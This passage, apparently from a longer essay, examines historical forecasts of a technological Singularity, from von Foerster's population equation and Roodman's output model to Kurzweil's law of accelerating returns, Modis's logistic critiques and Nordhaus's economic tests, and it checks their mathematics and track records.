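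Dorn was wrong about that. For three decades there were slightly more people than the equation predicted, and *Science* printed follow-ups in 1975 and 1987, the second titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". MacEachern has said that the equation did better than most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s (UA.News, *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true*, 2026). In SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), he says population fell below the curve in about 1993. In the abstract of his talk *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms still had population ahead of the curve in 1994. The curve missed the data it was fitted to by about 7 per cent, so a year's disagreement means little.

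Total population was a poor early indicator that the equation was failing. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. World population took 123 years to grow from one billion to two (1804 to 1927) and 47 years to grow from two billion to four (1927 to 1974), which looks hyperbolic. The equation then allowed about 23 years for the doubling from four billion to eight, but it took 48, ending in November 2022, when the United Nations announced the eighth billion. The growth rate could have revealed the problem much earlier. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist quoted by UA.News, says the rate peaked in the early 1960s, some thirty years before the total fell below the equation's curve.

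### Why the loop broke

Women had four children on average in the mid-1970s and have about 2.2 now, the demographer Frank Swiaczny says in dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*. The global birth rate is slightly less than half what it was in 1960. UA.News also blames von Foerster for failing to foresee longer lives, but the paper states that the human life span was steadily increasing. Longer lives add to the population, so they cannot directly explain why there are fewer people than the equation predicted.

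Von Foerster and his colleagues wrote that stopping population growth would require cutting the birth rate to about half and the average family to a little above two children, which is close to what has happened. They expected this to be extraordinarily difficult, and to become more difficult with time. Births fell without a worldwide "peoplo-stat", a mechanism for controlling population. China used coercion, but in most countries couples with better birth control and better prospects for each child chose smaller families. The population is still growing, by 0.83 per cent in 2026, because the large generations born earlier are now having children. The United Nations (2024) expects it to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

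In von Foerster's mechanism, more people produced more technology, which in turn supported more people. The first link may still hold, but the second failed because people who could afford more children stopped having them. No one could have foreseen this from the data up to 1958, since for most of that period more food did lead to more people.

The fitted population rises by a factor of about 28 between the time of Christ and 1958, and the curve typically missed the estimates by 7 per cent. If the 24 estimates were spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, the curve would explain about 99.5 per cent of their variation, yet it was useless for predicting the population in 2020. A close fit shows that a curve describes the period it was fitted to, but whether it continues to hold depends on whether the causes of growth stay the same.

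Von Foerster and his co-authors underestimated how far they were extrapolating. They wrote that they had to go only 4 per cent beyond their last data point, because 69 years is about 4 per cent of 1,958. But on their curve the population doubles about five times in the first 1,958 years and an unlimited number of times in the next 69, and no amount of past data could justify extrapolating that far.

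### From people to output

Later writers kept the feedback loop but measured different quantities. The economist Michael Kremer turned it into an economic model in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people therefore produce new technology twice as fast. He also assumed, following Thomas Malthus, that population rises until income falls back to subsistence, so better technology leads to a larger population rather than higher incomes. Together, these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to its size, as in von Foerster's equation.

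Kremer tested the model in two ways. He compared population with its growth rate from one million BC to 1990 and found that larger populations had grown faster over most of that period. He also used a natural experiment that began around 10,000 BC, when melting ice sheets raised the seas and separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. The model predicts that the largest region, with the most inventors, should advance fastest. By about 1500, the regions' levels of technology ranked in order of size, as predicted, from the Old World down to Flinders Island, where the inhabitants had died out. This is better evidence than fitting another curve to the same population totals, but it covers only five regions, and the larger ones also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate.

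Kremer's model lets population growth fall once people become rich enough, so unlike von Foerster's, it can accommodate the slowdown after the 1960s. However, Kremer wrote after the slowdown had begun, so his model did not predict it.

If people stop turning extra income into extra children, output per person can keep rising, so output became the natural quantity to extrapolate. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen expected feedback between social and technological advances to lead to a singularity around 2040, which he interpreted as the web turning into a "global brain". It was reasonable to switch from population to output after the population forecast failed, but the new forecast has to be tested separately, because the three decades in which population matched the old forecast are not evidence for the new one.

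David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the most careful attempt in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He fitted a model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. Earlier models produced a single smooth curve, but Roodman's includes random shocks and so produces a range of possible futures. The median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047. Roodman did not think output could become infinite, so he treated the result as a sign that the model leaves something out. He also took it as a reason not to assume that the future will be stable. When he added natural resources that people can use up, the model could also produce a collapse.

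*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who describe singularities as idealisations that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". By that limited standard, von Foerster's equation did fairly well. There was a change of regime, but it was a slowdown in population growth, and it came about sixty years before the predicted date.

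A median date is hard to refute because half of the model's futures explode later, but the growth rate can be checked sooner. If output followed the simple curve 1/(2047 − t), it would be growing by nearly 5 per cent a year in 2026. The world economy grows by about 3 per cent a year, and its growth has not sped up since the 1960s. The shocks in Roodman's model allow for slow periods, but the longer this one lasts, the more it resembles the slowdown in population growth.

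### A hyperbola or a few jumps

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson instead fitted the same history with the three periods of steady growth that Sandberg's survey describes (hunting, farming and industry). Each period raised world output by a factor of a few hundred, and growth in each was over a hundred times faster than in the last. Hanson wrote that this "weakly suggests" a new growth mode within the next century.

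"Weakly" is apt, because there are only two jumps between three modes. The industrial rate is also more a product of the fit than an observation. Doubling every 6.3 years is growth of 11.6 per cent a year, several times faster than world output grows by ordinary measures.

If growth is hyperbolic, the economy normally accelerates, and the slow decades since the 1960s are the anomaly. If growth comes in jumps, it is normally steady between them. The next jump would then need its own cause, as the jumps to farming and industry did, and its date could not be predicted from past output.

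Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the evidence is not good enough to decide between the two readings. Most population figures from before 1500 are guesses. Figures for ancient output are worse, because scholars largely obtain them by multiplying the population guesses by an assumed income close to subsistence. There is good evidence that growth sped up enormously around the Industrial Revolution, but both readings predict that.

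Between 5000 BC and AD 1, von Foerster's curve multiplies population by about 3.4. An exponential with the same start and end differs from it by at most about 21 per cent, around 2000 BC. To tell the curves apart, historians would need to know the population at that time more precisely than they know it for AD 1, for which published estimates differ by about a factor of two.

Garfinkel's objection removes a reason for believing that growth was hyperbolic, and with it most of the support for a date like 2047, though growth may still have been hyperbolic. The objection does less damage to Kremer's mechanism, which is also supported by evidence from the separated regions.

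### Whether AI could restore the loop

Defenders have a reply that does not depend on ancient data. The loop broke because extra wealth no longer produced extra people. In *1960*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2019) called this the cancellation of the singularity and suggested that AI might revive it by turning money into researchers. A country that doubles its income does not double its number of scientists, and training a new one takes more than twenty years. If AI systems could do the scientists' work, a company could buy more of those systems with last year's profits. The text accompanying the SSC Podcast (2019) recording of the post describes its later parts as very speculative.

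The argument is mathematically sound. If the growth rate of output is proportional to the number of workers, output grows only exponentially when that number is fixed, but hyperbolically when it rises in proportion to output. Growth would then be hyperbolic again, with machines rather than children adding to the workforce. The nine months of a human pregnancy would no longer limit growth, although chip factories and power stations would still have to be built.

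The argument also assumes that machines can replace people in all the necessary work and that returns do not diminish too quickly. If machines did 90 per cent of the work instantly and people still had to do the rest at the old speed, research would become ten times faster and then stop accelerating. This would be one of Hanson's jumps rather than a hyperbola. According to Kendiukhov, economists have disliked models of explosive growth partly because evidence was lacking and partly because the models leave out diminishing returns.

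If the reply is right, the case for a Singularity depends on what AI systems can do, and two thousand years of population figures add little to it. Von Foerster's equation had no term for computers. Roodman's date of 2047 would be right only by coincidence, because no one could predict from the history of output before 2019 when machines would be able to replace researchers.

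## Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated from trends in technology, whereas von Foerster used population and Roodman used economic output. Kurzweil set out his "law of accelerating returns" in a 2001 essay and expanded it into a book in 2005. It is the best-known attempt to date the Singularity from a trend. Unlike von Foerster's equation, it does not predict that any quantity will become infinite.

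### S-curves that join into an exponential

Kurzweil argues that each technology follows an S-curve. When engineers reach its limits and progress levels off, a new technology takes over with its own S-curve. Computing had gone through five such technologies by 2001: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted 49 machines by how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. The number had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote.

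Kurzweil gave two reasons for the acceleration. Better computers help engineers design the next ones, and cheaper computing attracts more money for research. The first effect alone gives exponential growth, and the second makes the growth rate itself rise.

The law's weak point is its assumption that a new technology will always be ready when an old one reaches its limits. Suppose each technology improves computing a thousandfold in 20 years and then stops. If a successor is always ready, computing improves a thousandfold every 20 years indefinitely, but if one successor is missing, progress levels off. Kurzweil argued that an evolutionary process never runs short of resources, because each stage supplies better tools and human ingenuity supplies new options. This explains why people keep looking for a successor, but it doesn't show that one must exist. Jets replaced propellers on long flights,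 for example, but today's airliners cruise no faster than those of the 1960s.

Kurzweil's fitted formula is a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate also grows exponentially. Its doubling time falls from about 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and 0.7 years in 2045, but never reaches zero. His derivation mistakenly ends with (b^(ct))^(dt), which he called a double exponential. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the expression equals b^(cdt²), which grows faster than an exponential but more slowly than a double exponential. His assumptions do give a double exponential when solved correctly. The mistake does not affect his dates, which agree with the fitted formula.

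Kurzweil thought a mathematical singularity unlikely. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Kurzweil preferred double-exponential growth partly because it has no vertical asymptote, and that he could not see how infinite knowledge could come "from a finite world". Critics who object that nothing can grow to infinity are therefore disputing a claim Kurzweil did not make.

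### Where 2029 and 2045 come from

Kurzweil's date for human-level AI depends on several earlier predictions. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) expected supercomputers to have enough power to emulate human intelligence by 2010, and personal computers by 2020. He expected researchers to scan the brain in increasing detail and turn their findings into software by the mid-2020s. With this hardware and software, computers would by the end of the 2020s pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) also quotes his much stronger prediction for 2029, that an AI will "do everything that any human being can do."

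Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, 2045, depends on a threshold he chose. He picked that year because, on his projections, the machine intelligence built during it would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. If computing power doubles every year, a thousandfold increase takes about ten years, so a threshold of a million times would have given roughly 2035, and a trillion times roughly 2055.

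His sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, came out in June 2024 and kept both dates. Because the dates have stayed fixed, his predictions are easier to test than those of forecasters who always put AI twenty or thirty years away.

Kurzweil's broader claim about progress is much harder to test. He wrote that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so a century of progress at the rate of 2000 would take only 25 years. That figure is correct if each decade counts at its final rate: ten years at twice the 2000 rate, ten at four times and five at eight times add up to 100 years of progress. If the rate doubles smoothly, 25 years produce only about 67 years of progress, and the full century takes 30. The larger problem is that Kurzweil never said how to measure a "year of progress".

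### The milestone chart

The book includes a chart called "Countdown to Singularity", which plots major events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The intervals shrink from two billion years, between the first life and the first complex cells, to 14 years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web, and the points fall close to a straight line.

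Some of that straightness is guaranteed. The next event on a list must also lie in the past, so the gap after an event can't be longer than the time from that event to the present, and every point lies below the diagonal. An event from ten thousand years ago can be followed by a gap of several thousand years, while the gap after an event from twenty years ago can be at most twenty years.

Selective memory can produce the rest of the apparent acceleration. Even if important events happened at a constant rate of one every 25 years, a chronicler in 2000 would list only a few of them, each half as long ago as the one before, because people remember recent events better than distant ones. A chronicler in 1800 would select events in the same way.

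| Years before the chronicler's present | Event listed in 2000 | Event listed in 1800 | Years to the next event listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | AD 400 | AD 200 | 800 |
| 800 | 1200 | 1000 | 400 |
| 400 | 1600 | 1400 | 200 |
| 200 | 1800 | 1600 | 100 |
| 100 | 1900 | 1700 | 50 |
| 50 | 1950 | 1750 | 25 |
| 25 | 1975 | 1775 | None yet |

Both chroniclers get the same straight line, and each line suggests that history is accelerating towards a climax in the chronicler's own lifetime. If someone in 2000 plots the older list, the points no longer fall on a straight line. The events of AD 200 and 1750 are by then 1,800 and 250 years back, a ratio of about 7, while the gap between each event and the next still shrinks by a factor of 32. The straight line therefore depends on measuring from the chronicler's own present.

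Kurzweil answered the charge that he chose events selectively by saying that fifteen lists, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, show the same pattern. Combining the lists removes one person's quirks but not a bias they all share, and all fifteen come from people living at about the same time.

The chart is also evidence for the wrong kind of growth. An exponential is a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic. When both axes are logarithmic and each gap is half the distance to the present, the line describes a hyperbola, with infinitely many events crowded in before the present. The writer Kevin Kelly made use of this in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay of 2006. He reproduced a version of the chart that the journalist Kevin Drum had continued up to the current date, and on it the Singularity was happening already. Kelly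 added that Benjamin Franklin would have got the same result in 1800. (Franklin had died ten years earlier, but anyone else alive in 1800 would do.)

In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), Kurzweil called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He said that a line can be extended only when the time axis is linear, and that these charts show only that change has sped up in the past. He was right about the mathematics, but this is a large concession because it means the chart can't be used as a forecast, even though its title includes the word "countdown".

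Change has probably sped up. Few people doubt that the gap between farming and industry was shorter than the gap between stone tools and farming. But the chart cannot measure how much change has sped up, because a history with no acceleration could produce the same line. A better test would use lists compiled in earlier centuries, or choose a rule for counting events before looking at their dates.

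### Why an exponential has no knee

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", when an exponential trend becomes noticeable and, soon after, explosive. The blog post *singularity is near* (2005) objected the same month that exponential curves do not have knees. Where the bend appears depends on the length of the chart, as does the position of Broderick's Spike.

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year. On a chart that ends at year 10, the apparent knee, where the curve passes a tenth of its final height, falls about two-thirds of the way through year 7. If the chart runs to year 20, the knee moves to year 17. It is always a little over three doublings before the end of the chart, so on any chart drawn up to today, the bend appears to have just happened.

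Defining the knee as the point where the slope reaches one unit a year also makes its position depend on the choice of units. The same quantity reaches that slope after about six months, or after about ten and a half years if it is counted in thousands.

Kelly went too far in concluding that the Singularity "is always near" and that the idea is therefore meaningless. He also confused the two kinds of chart by describing the line on the doubly logarithmic one as exponential. Kurzweil agreed in his reply that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but pointed out that its effects vary. When the network that preceded the Internet grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three years, only a few thousand scientists noticed, but the Internet's growth from 10 million to 80 million at the same rate changed ordinary life.

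This is a good defence, but it moves the argument away from the curve. A network with 80 million nodes matters because of what people can do with it. A date for the Singularity therefore needs a reason why a particular amount of computing will transform the world. Kurzweil offers a reason for 2029, the computing power of a human brain, but nothing comparable for 2045.

### Modis and the missing ceiling

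Kurzweil took some of his milestone data from Theodore Modis, a physicist who makes business forecasts. Modis had combined thirteen lists into 28 clusters of events. Kurzweil plotted the clusters as further evidence of acceleration, but Modis drew the opposite conclusion from them.

Modis's general objection is that natural growth which looks exponential always turns out to be logistic. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he also tried to estimate how much growth remains. When a logistic curve reaches 13 per cent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15 per cent above it, and he thought most people could tell the two apart at that point. If that point is Kurzweil's knee, the ceiling is only about seven times higher than the present level. He got a factor of 14 from American oil production.

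Modis supported these figures by claiming that a process below 10 per cent of its ceiling cannot seriously affect society. Computer chips are a counterexample. A leading processor had about a million transistors around 1990, and the largest chips now have well over ten billion. Chips were therefore at less than 0.01 per cent of their eventual ceiling in 1990, when computers had already changed banking, offices and air travel.

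Kurzweil accepts that there is a ceiling. He wrote that computing will approach the limits of matter and energy within a couple of centuries, long after the Singularity. Modis replied that a series of small S-curves is bounded by a larger S-curve. Both may be right, but they disagree about how high the larger curve goes. Early data provide very little evidence about its height because they fit an exponential almost as well as an S-curve.

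Modis's own forecasts show that an estimated ceiling can be badly wrong. He put the ceiling for Internet use at 72 per cent of people in the United States, and expected the European Union to stay close to 67 per cent. About nine in ten people in both places now use it. He allowed that new growth might begin after a pause of about ten years, but a ceiling that can be replaced whenever growth continues doesn't rule out much. He did better with AIDS. A logistic curve fitted to data up to 1988 put the ceiling for AIDS at 2.3 per cent of American deaths, and later figures followed the curve until 1995.

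World population is a more extreme example. Modis's logistic curve for 1900 to 2009 levels off below 10 billion people, but his curve for the period since the time of Christ levels off at 1,750 billion. He gave a margin of up to 75 per cent for the second ceiling, which is far too small to cover the difference. He also wrote that the second curve was 23 per cent complete, which would mean about 400 billion people were already alive.

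### What the 28 milestones predicted

Modis analyzed the milestones again in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024). He assumed that all 28 were equally important and that the complexity each one added was inversely proportional to the time until the next. A milestone followed by a 10-year gap thus adds ten times as much complexity as one followed by a 100-year gap. He then fitted two curves to the results and derived dates from each.

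| Next milestones | Logistic fit | "Exponential" fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30th | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31st | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32nd | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33rd | 2515 | 2021 |

Modis counted no new milestones by 2021 and concluded that the exponential had failed. Few critics of the Singularity have offered a test this specific, but Modis tested a different curve from the one Kurzweil defended. Modis's fit is exponential in each milestone's position in the sequence, not in calendar time. Each gap is less than half as long as the one before (6.5 years, then 3.1, 1.5 and 0.7), so the fit implies infinitely many milestones by about 2021. Plotted against calendar time, the fit is a hyperbola, which Kurzweil had rejected.

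Deciding what counts as a milestone is also a matter of judgement. Modis wrote that there had been many small ones since the 1990s but "nothing like the Internet, DNA, or nuclear energy". Others might count gene editing or large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. It can take decades to see how important a discovery is, so a cautious judge will always find few milestones in the most recent years.

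Modis's alternative, a logistic curve, has the same fault as Kurzweil's chart. The curve reaches its midpoint almost exactly at the last milestone, which would mean that the people who made the lists happened to live at the moment of fastest change in the history of the universe. Lists that cover recent events more densely would produce the same coincidence. Modis found that the two curves fitted the old data about equally well, except at the final point. His forecast can still clearly fail if historians come to agree that a milestone of the highest importance occurred between 1995 and the early 2030s.

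### Three waves of AI systems

In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) applied S-curves to AI alone. They modelled the yearly running total of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023 as the sum of three logistic curves, one for each wave of enthusiasm for AI. The first wave grew fastest in 1957, the second in 1993 and the third, which includes large language models, in 2024. They expected the third wave to fade between 2035 and 2040 unless a fundamental breakthrough came first, and concluded that the Singularity was unlikely in the foreseeable future.

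The projected peak lies just after the end of the data. In 2023 the third curve had reached about 42 per cent of its estimated ceiling of 1,665 systems, so the total did not yet show the slowdown needed to determine the ceiling. When the researchers fitted the same kind of curve separately to systems from universities, companies and collaborations between the two, the three ceilings added up to only 1,192. A few systems may belong to none of these groups, but probably not the hundreds needed to explain the difference.

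The comparison with other models is closer than the paper's conclusion implies. The three-wave model easily beat a plain exponential but barely beat the log-periodic power law, a model developed to detect a build-up towards a critical date when a trend must break. The three-wave model scored 168.55 and the power law 168.88 on the Akaike information criterion, which combines closeness of fit with a penalty for extra parameters. Lower scores are better, but statisticians usually treat a difference of less than 2 as no reason to prefer either model. Jin and colleagues also judged every model on the same data they had fitted it to. They could have fitted the models to the years before 2015 and checked them against the years after.

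A running total of AI systems is a poor measure of progress towards the Singularity. It counts a system that translates a few sentences the same as one that writes software, and it can never fall. If companies built fewer systems but each was far more capable, the total would grow more slowly even as AI progress accelerated.

The results also fit Kurzweil's picture better than the researchers suggest. Under his law, technologies rise and level off one after another, which is what the researchers found. Their ceilings for the three waves are 15, 63 and 1,665 systems, so the second is about four times the first and the third about 26 times the second. If a fourth, larger wave comes, the overall curve will keep accelerating, but nothing in the model indicates whether one will.

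### Kurzweil's record on computers and on people

Kurzweil has made so many predictions for specific years that people have tried to score them. He graded his own predictions for 2009 and judged the great majority correct. Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to rate them on a scale from true to false, and they gave Kurzweil a much lower mark. When Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, failures outnumbered successes.

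The accuracy score a forecast receives depends heavily on how the grader divides the text into predictions. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 "computers will disappear", that glasses and contact lenses would write images directly onto the retina, and that everyone would have very fast wireless Internet at all times. This is false if graded as a single prediction, but splitting it into three gives two failures and one partial success, because smartphones were spreading by then. The grader must also decide whether to count devices that exist only in a laboratory.

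The predictions below come from Kurzweil's essay and book and are not a random sample. Forecasts about computers are separated from forecasts about biology and daily life.

| Prediction | Due | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer matches the brain's raw power | 2010 | Two or three years late on his 2001 estimate of the brain |
| $1,000 buys the brain's raw power | 2020–2023 | Missed on his 2001 estimate |
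| Computers read documents and model what they have read | 2010s | Roughly right, perhaps slightly late |
| Drugs let people eat freely without gaining weight | 2008–2013 | Wrong |
| Scientists understand in detail how every brain region works | 2025 | Wrong |
| Tiny machines make almost any product from cheap materials | 2020s | Nowhere near, with three years left |

Kurzweil's forecasts overestimated computing power by large factors, but hardware lagged behind them by only a few years. In 2001 he estimated that the brain performs 20 million billion calculations a second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power in about 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card released in October 2022, cost $1,599, or a little under $1,000 in 2001 prices. It could do about 660 trillion calculations a second at the low precision that suits neural networks, about a thirtieth of Kurzweil's figure.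 His formula reaches 660 trillion in early 2019, so the card was less than four years late. At ordinary precision it could do 83 trillion, which made it between six and seven years late.

The delay matters more for the theory than for the dates. The formula put the doubling time for computing per dollar at just over 14 months in 2000, falling below 11 by 2022. Even the more generous measure for 2022 implies an average doubling time of about 15 months from the formula's figure for 2000. Computing per dollar continued to grow exponentially, but these figures show no sign that the growth rate itself also rose exponentially.

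The estimate of the brain's computing speed is also uncertain. In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil gave a range from 100 trillion to 10,000 trillion calculations a second. The card easily exceeds the low end but falls well short of the high end, so a critic and a defender could both claim to be right.

Kurzweil's method works best when the predicted result follows directly from a measured trend. In 1990 sceptics noted that biologists had spent a year reading one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and thought the rest would take a century. If the share read doubled every year, reaching the whole genome would take about 13 years, and the project finished within its planned fifteen.

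Medicine and daily life depend on much more than price trends. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that this would take five to ten years, because researchers had already done it in mice by blocking a gene. The drugs that have since transformed the treatment of obesity work mostly by reducing appetite. Nobody could have learned from a price curve whether a treatment for mice would be safe in people, or whether people would want computers in their contact lenses.

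### The 2029 date with three years left

Kurzweil's date of 2029 for general AI looks much more plausible now than it did a few years ago. AI researchers surveyed in 2022 expected it to take several decades, but by July 2026 one of Metaculus's two median dates for general AI was before 2029 and the other was after.

The version of Kurzweil's Turing test prediction in his 2005 book is the easier one to meet, because the summary in the first chapter doesn't specify the length of the conversation or the skill of the judge. Both affect whether a machine passes, since one that fools an untrained judge for five minutes may not fool an expert for two hours. Jin and colleagues note that some researchers already suspected that GPT-4, released in 2023, had passed the Turing test.

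Even if machines pass a strict test by 2029, Kurzweil will have been largely wrong about the mechanism. He expected the software of intelligence to come mainly from scanning the brain and copying how its regions work. Companies instead trained large neural networks on enormous amounts of text. Those networks are loosely inspired by neurons, but building them did not require a map of the brain. In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil treated brain scanning as proof that the software was achievable, not as the only way to get it. The date could therefore be right without brain scanning, but this also means that his timetable for neuroscience gave little reason to choose 2029. His hardware forecast supports the date better, since the networks needed the cheap computing he had predicted, which arrived a few years late.

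The stronger claim, that an AI will do everything any human being can do, is much further from being met. It includes physical work, so however well machines converse, the claim will have failed if no machine at the end of 2029 can walk into an unfamiliar house, find a leaking pipe behind a wall and repair it as well as a good plumber.

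## William Nordhaus's economic tests

Kurzweil's charts measure computers, which could keep improving without speeding up growth in the rest of the economy. William Nordhaus, an American economist who won a Nobel Prize in 2018 for his work on climate change, asked what national accounts would look like if a Singularity were on the way. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017) reports that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2014. But American productivity growth peaked in the 1950s and then slowed. The 2017 paper was a working draft, and the final version appeared in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* (Nordhaus 2021).

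Nordhaus dated the Singularity to the time when economic growth passes 20 per cent a year, a rate at which an economy doubles in less than four years. This gives the forecast a measurable threshold, but the threshold is for economic growth rather than machine intelligence. Machines could outdo every mathematician alive while the economy grew by 3 per cent a year, in which case Vinge might claim that his forecast had come true even though Nordhaus's threshold had not been met.

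### Why everything depends on substitution

Nordhaus started from the premise that "the economy does not run on bits alone". Production also needs what he called "stuff", meaning labour, energy and natural resources. The boost that cheap information gives to growth depends on how easily it can replace these inputs.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is roughly the percentage by which firms increase their use of one input, relative to another, when its relative price falls by 1 per cent. Suppose the price of information halves relative to the price of labour. If the elasticity is 1.25, firms use about 2.4 times as much information per worker, so their spending on it rises by 19 per cent relative to wages. If the elasticity is 0.8, they use only 1.7 times as much, and relative spending falls by 13 per cent. If the elasticity is 1, relative spending stays the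 same.

If the elasticity of substitution between inputs is above 1, the fast-improving input takes a growing share of all spending, and the economy's growth rate moves toward that input's. If it is below 1, the input becomes so cheap that further improvement hardly matters, and the slow-improving inputs limit growth. For example, a restaurant owner whose booking software becomes free still has to pay the cook.

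In the standard formula that Nordhaus used, with a fixed number of workers and a constant elasticity σ, labour's share of income changes in proportion to output raised to the power (1 − σ)/σ. When σ is 0.8, that power is 0.25. If workers start with 70 per cent of income, their share can rise only to 100 per cent, so even an infinite amount of information could raise output to no more than (1/0.7)^4, or about 4.2, times its starting level. When σ is 1.25, the power is −0.2, and output can grow without limit as labour's share shrinks towards zero.

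Cheap information could also speed up growth if spending shifted towards fast-improving sectors. Nordhaus called this growth euphoria, the reverse of the "cost disease" described by the economist William Baumol, in which services that improve slowly take a growing share of spending. Growth euphoria could not cause a Singularity, because the economy would only approach the growth rate of its fastest sector. Nordhaus compared prices and spending across American consumption since 1929 and found a slight drift towards the slow sectors, which lowered growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. The figures for 1990 to 2013 suggest the opposite drift, but it is too weak to rule out chance.

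### A simulation with steady progress and accelerating growth

Nordhaus's simulation uses an elasticity of 1.25 and keeps the number of workers constant. Information capital becomes 10 per cent more productive every year, so a machine bought next year does the work of 1.1 of this year's machines. Growth accelerates even though this rate is constant, because people invest part of capital's output in more capital and the fixed number of workers limits output less and less.

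The table applies the formula to an economy in which capital initially receives 30 per cent of income, an illustrative figure. "Effective capital" adjusts for quality, so a machine that is twice as good counts as two. The last three columns are multiples of the starting level.

| Capital's share of income | Effective capital | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 per cent | 69 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
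| 80 per cent | 71,000 | 525 | 150 |
| 95 per cent | 171 million | 538,000 | 38,000 |

By the third row, workers' share of income has fallen from 70 to 20 per cent, but their wages are 150 times higher because output has grown so much. At 10 per cent a year, improvements alone would take 117 years to raise effective capital 71,000-fold, but investment also adds machines, which speeds up the process. In Nordhaus's run, growth passes 20 per cent a year when capital's share reaches about 80 per cent. Growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years, and by year 80 wages are rising by 200 per cent a year.

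Even this path has no mathematical singularity. Once capital does almost all the work, output follows a double exponential like Kurzweil's.

The favorable result for wages depends on treating all workers alike. Nordhaus noted that if machines can perfectly replace unskilled workers, the unskilled wage falls along with the price of machines. His example was the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, people who could add several columns of figures at once. Employers paid them a premium until adding machines made the job obsolete. Who would benefit also depends on who owns the machines, a question Nordhaus left to politics.

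### The six tests

If the American economy is on this path, several statistics should already be moving in particular directions. The table lists the six tests that Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* attributes to the 2021 article. The 2017 draft has the same tests, and the figures, results and dates come from that draft.

| Prediction | American data | Result | Projected date |
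|---|---|---|---|
| The elasticity between capital and labour is above 1 | Estimates for 1948–2014 range from 0.66 to 1.12 | Ambiguous | None |
| Productivity growth is rising | About 1.0 per cent a year in 2000–14, well below the 1950s | Negative | None |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Up by about 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital is rising ever faster relative to output | The ratio fell by 0.2 per cent a year in 2000–12 | Negative | None |
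| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | 4.6 per cent in 1960, 10.1 per cent in 2012 | Positive | More than 100 years away |
| Official statistics are hiding rapid productivity growth | No general acceleration outside the computer industry, 1987–2014 | Negative | None |

Nordhaus concluded that the Singularity was "not near", and he kept that conclusion in 2021. Counting passes and failures is a poor way to read the table because some tests are more informative than others. A country whose workforce is barely growing cannot approach economic growth of 20 per cent a year without a large rise in productivity growth. A rise in capital's share of income is weaker evidence because it can happen for reasons unrelated to computers. Some economists suspect that much of the American increase comes from housing or from errors in measurement.

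The elasticity test is ambiguous because capital's share of American income has risen since about 1980 for reasons the data do not easily separate. Firms may find it easy to replace workers with capital, or new technology may have favoured capital for some other reason. When Nordhaus allowed for a steady drift in technology, his main estimate of the elasticity fell from 1.08 to 0.66. A Singularity is possible only if the elasticity is above 1. Earlier estimates ranged from 0.7 to about 1.25.

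Information capital looked more promising over the long run. Nordhaus calculated an elasticity of 1.57 for information-processing equipment between 1929 and 2015. But it was only 0.71 after 2000, when computers kept getting cheaper and firms did not buy enough extra ones to maintain computers' share of spending. The elasticity for software was still above 1, at 1.25.

### How firm the dates are

Nordhaus estimated that capital's share of income would reach 80 per cent in 2100, in effect by adding 0.47 percentage points a year to a share of about 40 per cent. His summary table instead gives 100 years, which would be about 2117. A straight line seems an odd way to date an acceleration. Assuming that the ratio of capital income to labour income grows by a constant percentage is closer to the model and gives a similar answer of about 90 years.

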